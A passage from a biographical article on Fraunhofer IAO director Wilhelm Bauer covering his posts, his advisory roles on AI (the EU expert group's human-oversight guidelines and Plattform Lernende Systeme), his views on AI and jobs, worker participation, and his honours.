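After handing over to Riedel, Bauer remained one of IAO's directors. Fraunhofer IAO's *Neuer Vorsitz im Fraunhofer-Verbund Innovationsforschung* (2023), which announced that he had passed on the chair of Fraunhofer's innovation research group, calls him a member of the institute's management. His posts at IAT and Fraunhofer Italia ended in 2024, and he got a new post that December.

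The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Dieter Schwarz Stiftung und Fraunhofer bauen Forschungsstandort Heilbronn aus* (2024) announced that the Dieter Schwarz Foundation would pay for a much larger site in Heilbronn. From 2025, six institutes would run eight research centres there as the Fraunhofer Heilbronn Research and Innovation Centres (HNFIZ). The centres' subjects range from cybersecurity and robotics to training for new skills and combining AI with quantum computing. The start-up funding, whose amount the announcement does not give, runs until 2034. By then, about 300 full-time researchers should work for the centres, almost 200 of them in Heilbronn.

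A spokesperson group decides the overall strategy, and Bauer became its first chairman. His own institute leads the site and takes part in six of the eight centres, so he has considerable influence over what the foundation's money pays for. He said the centres would follow the usual Fraunhofer model and would have to win industry projects and competitive public grants in addition to the foundation's money. If they do, they will depend less on a single donor when the start-up funding ends. In 2026 two more institutes joined to set up a ninth centre, for AI chip design. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's announcement, *AI Chip Design From Heilbronn* (2026), quotes the president of Fraunhofer and managers of the two institutes but doesn't mention Bauer.

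In December 2026 Bauer most probably still holds both the IAO directorship and the Heilbronn chairmanship. The Rudolf-Diesel-Medaille profile listed both posts in November 2025, as does IAO's undated management page. That page may be somewhat out of date, because it still lists Hölzle as technology adviser to the state's economics minister, a post that ended in 2026 according to her own profile. According to the 2024 announcement, Bauer would chair the Heilbronn group "initially", and he was born in 1957, so a change could come at any time.

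His third post is more doubtful. Bauer's CV lists him as acting head of Fraunhofer IRB, an information centre for planning and building at the same Stuttgart address as IAO. IRB runs databases and a publishing house for the construction trade. In 2023 it had a budget of about €9.7 million and was trying to change from an information service into a research institute. In its *Jahresbericht 2023*, Marc Rüger signs the foreword as deputy director, and Bauer appears in a group photograph with the advisory board although he is not listed as a member. Both details fit with Bauer being formally in charge while Rüger ran IRB day to day.

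But Fraunhofer IRB's undated *Kontakt* page lists only Rüger under *Institutsleitung* (institute management), and the November 2025 profile of Bauer doesn't mention IRB. Rüger has probably taken over since, in which case the CV needs a second correction.

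## Advisory offices, views on AI and work, and honours

From 2016, while running Fraunhofer IAO, Bauer advised a state government, chaired a group of Fraunhofer institutes and joined two expert bodies on AI, one European and one German. The purpose of each office is easier to establish than his achievements in it, because the expert bodies published joint texts and his CV lists the posts without results.

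### Technology commissioner of Baden-Württemberg

On 16 November 2016 the state's premier, Winfried Kretschmann, and its economics minister, Nicole Hoffmeister-Kraut, announced Bauer's appointment as technology commissioner. His main task, according to Fraunhofer IAO, was to recommend ways of moving research results from institutes into companies, especially small and medium-sized ones. He was also to analyse important technologies and their market prospects, suggest how to make new technology more acceptable to the public, and report regularly on how far the state's industry had digitalised. The government expected a first set of measures and a roadmap from him in the first half of 2017.

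Hoffmeister-Kraut put Baden-Württemberg's spending on research and development at 4.8% of GDP, well above the EU's 2020 target of 3%. But a family firm with 80 employees that makes valves may have nobody with time to follow the institutes' work. Bauer wanted support for such firms in every sector. He also argued that they should use their data to develop new business models, not just add digital technology to the old ones. The valve maker might, for example, sell its customers a forecast of when each valve will fail.

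Bauer held the post until 2023, but his CV doesn't list any measure, report or programme that came out of it. Hölzle later advised the economics minister on technology as well, so the ministry evidently saw some use in such an adviser, though this is weak evidence about Bauer's own advice.

He also had a stake in the subject, because state programmes that bring small firms together with research institutes could bring IAO contracts. Governments often accept this when they choose an adviser for his expertise. The number of small firms that kept using research after the subsidy ended would therefore be a better measure of his success than the number of new transfer programmes.

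### Chair of Fraunhofer's innovation researchers

Bauer was the first chairman of the Fraunhofer Group for Innovation Research, founded in 2017. Jakob Edler, who runs the Fraunhofer institute for systems and innovation research in Karlsruhe, succeeded him in July 2023. The heads of the member institutes elect the chair every three years, so they presumably elected Bauer twice. The group has five member institutes and a guest team from a sixth. They study how new technologies affect markets and society, and advise companies and governments on what to expect.

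Edler said that Bauer had built up the group and given it a clear aim. Farewell tributes are rarely critical, and Fraunhofer IAO published this one, but Edler had run a member institute since 2018 and had seen the work up close. The press release gives one concrete example of the group's research, a joint project on the Covid pandemic. Researchers compared German policy with that of other countries and recommended ways to manage future crises. The release calls this an important contribution to public debate but doesn't name any recommendation that a government adopted.

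### The European guidelines on human oversight

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in 2018 and appointed 52 members from research, business and civil society. Bauer was one of them, according to *Wilhelm Bauer*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy website. The group's best-known text is its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019. The members wrote it jointly, and no passage is attributed to him.

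The guidelines contain seven requirements, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". They describe three ways to organise the oversight, which are easiest to see in an invented case of an insurer that uses AI to settle claims:

- **Human in the loop.** A person can intervene in every decision. A clerk approves each claim before the insurer pays. The expert group thought that this was often neither possible nor desirable.
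- **Human on the loop.** A person can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitors it in operation. The clerk watches the flow of decisions and steps in when something looks wrong.
- **Human in command.** People oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social effects, and decide when to use it, if at all. The insurer might decide that AI will never handle injury claims.

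The group added a rule for choosing between them: the less oversight people have over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

Whether oversight works also depends on how the overseer's job is designed. If the clerk has to review 400 claims in an eight-hour day, that leaves 72 seconds for each, and most people would soon start clicking "approve" without checking. Clerks need enough time and knowledge to spot a bad decision, and permission to reject it. These are questions for work science, and the guidelines touch on them by suggesting that companies inform and consult workers throughout the introduction of an AI system.

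The guidelines were voluntary for companies, and the group's mandate ended in 2020. The EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to the guidelines in its preamble and makes one of the group's ideas, human oversight, a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

### Advice on introducing AI in companies

In 2017, Germany's research ministry launched Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of about 200 AI experts. Acatech, the national academy of engineering, of which Bauer is a member, was one of the bodies that had proposed it. Bauer and Elisabeth André, a computer scientist in Augsburg, headed the network's working group on work and human-machine interaction. Matthias Peissner, also of IAO, later replaced Bauer as André's co-head (Plattform Lernende Systeme, *Human-Machine Interaction*). Bauer stayed on as an ordinary member and is still listed on a page that includes an interview from July 2025 (Plattform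 Lernende Systeme, *WG 2*).

The group's main recommendations on introducing AI appeared in November 2020 as *Einführung von KI-Systemen in Unternehmen*. Sascha Stowasser, who runs a work science institute close to the metal industry's employers, and Oliver Suchy, who works for the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB), led a writing team that included Peissner but not Bauer. The text therefore shows what people from the employer and union sides could agree on.

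They divided the process into four phases and wanted employees and their representatives to take part in each. Suppose a company wants software that predicts machine breakdowns in its factory. In the first phase, managers and the works council, which employees elect to represent them, agree on the software's purpose and estimate its effects on jobs. They may notice that the machine logs record who was on duty, so the software could also show whose machines break down most often. In the second phase, they design the system and can decide to leave the names out. In the third, the company trains employees, writes new job descriptions, runs a trial, perhaps on one production line, and settles who is responsible if a mechanic ignores a warning. In the fourth phase, after the launch, the company keeps checking the system, because software that learns may behave differently a year later.

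Stowasser and Suchy wanted the procedure to vary by system, with more rules where a system could do more harm to people's rights and where the people affected have less freedom to act for themselves. For example, predicting which employee will resign would need more control than predicting which pump will fail.

The team also pointed out that the second forecast exposes a gap in German law. Works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, but the rules were not designed for software that *predicts* what employees will do. The team's suggestions included a permanent AI council with equal numbers from both sides, and "living agreements" that the parties revise as the system changes. These are some of the most specific proposals in the paper, and a company can adopt them without a new law. The team also asked for public money to train and advise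 works councils and smaller companies.

Bauer did sign some of the group's other texts. He was one of eleven authors of a 2020 Plattform Lernende Systeme paper with criteria for dividing work between people and AI. According to the paper, the division needs adjusting because learning systems can take over responsibility for certain tasks and so come to resemble an "actor". He and André also led a 2021 white paper on the skills AI requires and a survey report that followed it.

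### His own views on jobs and training

Bauer's most detailed statements on AI and jobs are in two undated interviews. The one with DWIH New York dates from between 2017 and 2022, judging by his job titles. The other, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *3 Questions for Wilhelm Bauer*, refers to the survey report, so it dates from late 2021 at the earliest. His examples of AI at work are search engines, translation tools and systems that detect defective parts. He doesn't mention chatbots or AI agents in either interview. According to his CV, he still gives keynote speeches on AI, but the interviews are a poor guide to his views on the systems companies use in 2026.

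In both interviews he was optimistic about jobs, provided companies changed their structures. He told DWIH New York that machines would take over more and more tasks, especially highly structured ones, while people would increasingly plan, organise and monitor the work. Robots would "take our jobs" only if companies kept their existing structures and just continued automating them. New products and services would create new jobs. In the later interview he said he was not worried that work would run out, and expected it to become more flexible and mobile.

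If a company automates a third of its assembly work and sells the same number of pumps, it needs fewer assemblers. It needs as many people as before only if it sells more pumps or something new, and the new work may require different people in a different town. Bauer acknowledged part of this problem when he said that targeted training would let "many" workers move up to more demanding tasks, which implies that some would not.

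The sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer (2026) writes in *Mit KI-Magie gegen den Fachkräftemangel?* that promises to replace human labour grew with each wave of digitalisation but hardly came true. She recalls predictions from the Industry 4.0 years that machines could take over up to 80% of manufacturing tasks in Germany. Although she was not replying to Bauer, her argument supports his view that work will not run out. He expected innovation to create new jobs, while she doubts that technology replaces as many as people claim. But her examples come from earlier technology. AI systems in 2026 can do much more than the factory software of the 2010s, so the failure of the old forecasts is weak evidence about the new ones.

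*KI-Kompetenzentwicklung bei Sach- und Produktionsarbeit* (André, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) gives context for Bauer's interview comments on training. It reports a survey of 50 specialists and managers about AI skills in clerical and production work. Most of their companies were still discussing strategy or running pilots. People who understood both AI and the company's own field were hard to find, and small firms in particular relied on training their own staff. Specialists and managers most needed further training, and people aged 30 to 39 had priority for courses. Companies rarely included low-skilled and agency workers in AI training.

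The survey had only 50 respondents, so it can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Even if the sample were random, a result of 60% would be compatible with a true figure between about 46% and 74%.

In the report, André and colleagues called for suitable courses for low-skilled workers. They expected AI to displace mainly routine tasks, so some of the workers most at risk were also among the least likely to get training. In the interview, Bauer spoke instead about the high motivation of many AI users and their excellent career opportunities. He was answering three short questions and may have run out of space, but a reader who knows only the interview would miss the report's main warning.

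The report's view of programming has also aged. Following an earlier classification of tasks, it listed programming among those that would become more important for people, but this was before language models could write working software. Bauer's advice in the interview that people must always check the results of learning systems for plausibility has aged better.

Norbert Huchler, a labour sociologist in the working group, raised a more basic objection to the white paper on skills. Huchler (2021), in *Vorstellung des Whitepapers „Kompetenzen für KI“ der Plattform Lernende Systeme (BMBF)*, called it a compromise between many parties. In his view, it mainly takes the perspective of larger companies, which decide what skills the new technology requires and then train people in them. It only touches on the opposite approach, which would suit smaller firms, of starting with what employees can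 already do and adapting the technology and the organisation to them.

That opposite approach is the basic idea of ergonomics. In his thesis Bauer wanted planners to fit the workbench to the worker, but the white paper's approach is mostly to fit the worker to the AI. He doesn't seem to have answered Huchler in public, but the 2020 criteria paper, which both men signed, partly answers him. Huchler cites it for the idea that companies should design technology so that people can learn and use their experience while they work.

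### Worker participation

Bauer told DWIH New York that Germany's social partnership, the system in which employers and unions negotiate with each other, works well and would help the country shape digital work responsibly. In the later interview he added that employees who use AI need room to make their own decisions. He also recommended explainable AI, which shows users how a system reaches its results and lets them change or challenge a decision. The two recommendations belong together because an explanation alone would not let users do this. If shift-planning software shows a nurse that she got six night shifts because of her past absences, she knows what to object to, but someone still needs the authority to change the rota.

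The unions are less satisfied with the present system. In DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), the confederation's chair, Yasmin Fahimi, says the way German companies introduce and organise AI is often problematic. The DGB wants clear new rules on co-determination, employee representatives' legal right to take part in company decisions. It was not responding to Bauer, and he doesn't appear to have replied. The two positions are partly compatible, since someone can value social partnership and still want to strengthen it by law. But Bauer didn't ask for such a law in either interview, while Stowasser, Suchy and their co-authors had at least identified the gap in 2020.

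Bauer has worked with union experts for years. Nadine Müller of the service workers' union ver.di co-edited *Arbeit in der digitalisierten Welt*, a collection of practical examples from publicly funded research, with Bauer, Mütze-Niewöhner and others. In November 2026, Fraunhofer IAO and ver.di published a joint position paper, *Gute Arbeit mit KI*, which presents ten theses on how companies can use AI's potential and still protect good working conditions. The summary credits the institute and the union but no individual, so the theses are IAO's position, under Hölzle's overall responsibility, and can't be attributed to Bauer personally.

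The same goes for the advice on AI specialists' working conditions in *Gestaltungsempfehlungen für die Arbeit von KI-Fachkräften* (Bienzeisler, von Keudell and Funder, 2023), which Bauer only co-edited.

### Boards and honours

Bauer chairs the supervisory board of Liebich & Partner, a consultancy in Baden-Baden, and sits on the advisory boards of several medium-sized companies. His CV doesn't name those companies or date any of these posts, so it is unclear whether they overlapped with his years of advising the state on smaller firms. He also volunteers on the technical and scientific advisory board of the Rudolf Diesel trustees and on the jury for the Joseph von Fraunhofer Prize.

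Fraunhofer IAO lists three honours in his CV and gives no reason for any of them.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Connection with Bauer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | "Übermorgenmacher" (roughly, "maker of the day after tomorrow") | State of Baden-Württemberg | He became its technology commissioner four years later |
| 2022 | Medal of Honour | VDI, the Association of German Engineers | His professional association, separate from his employer |
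| 2023 | Fraunhofer Medal | Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft | His employer |

The 2012 award can't have rewarded his work as commissioner, but Kretschmann headed both the government that gave Bauer the award and the one that later appointed him. The Fraunhofer Medal came the year after he gave up the executive directorship and probably recognised long service. The VDI medal is the only one of the three from a body that was neither his employer nor a government he advised, so the missing reason for it is more regrettable.
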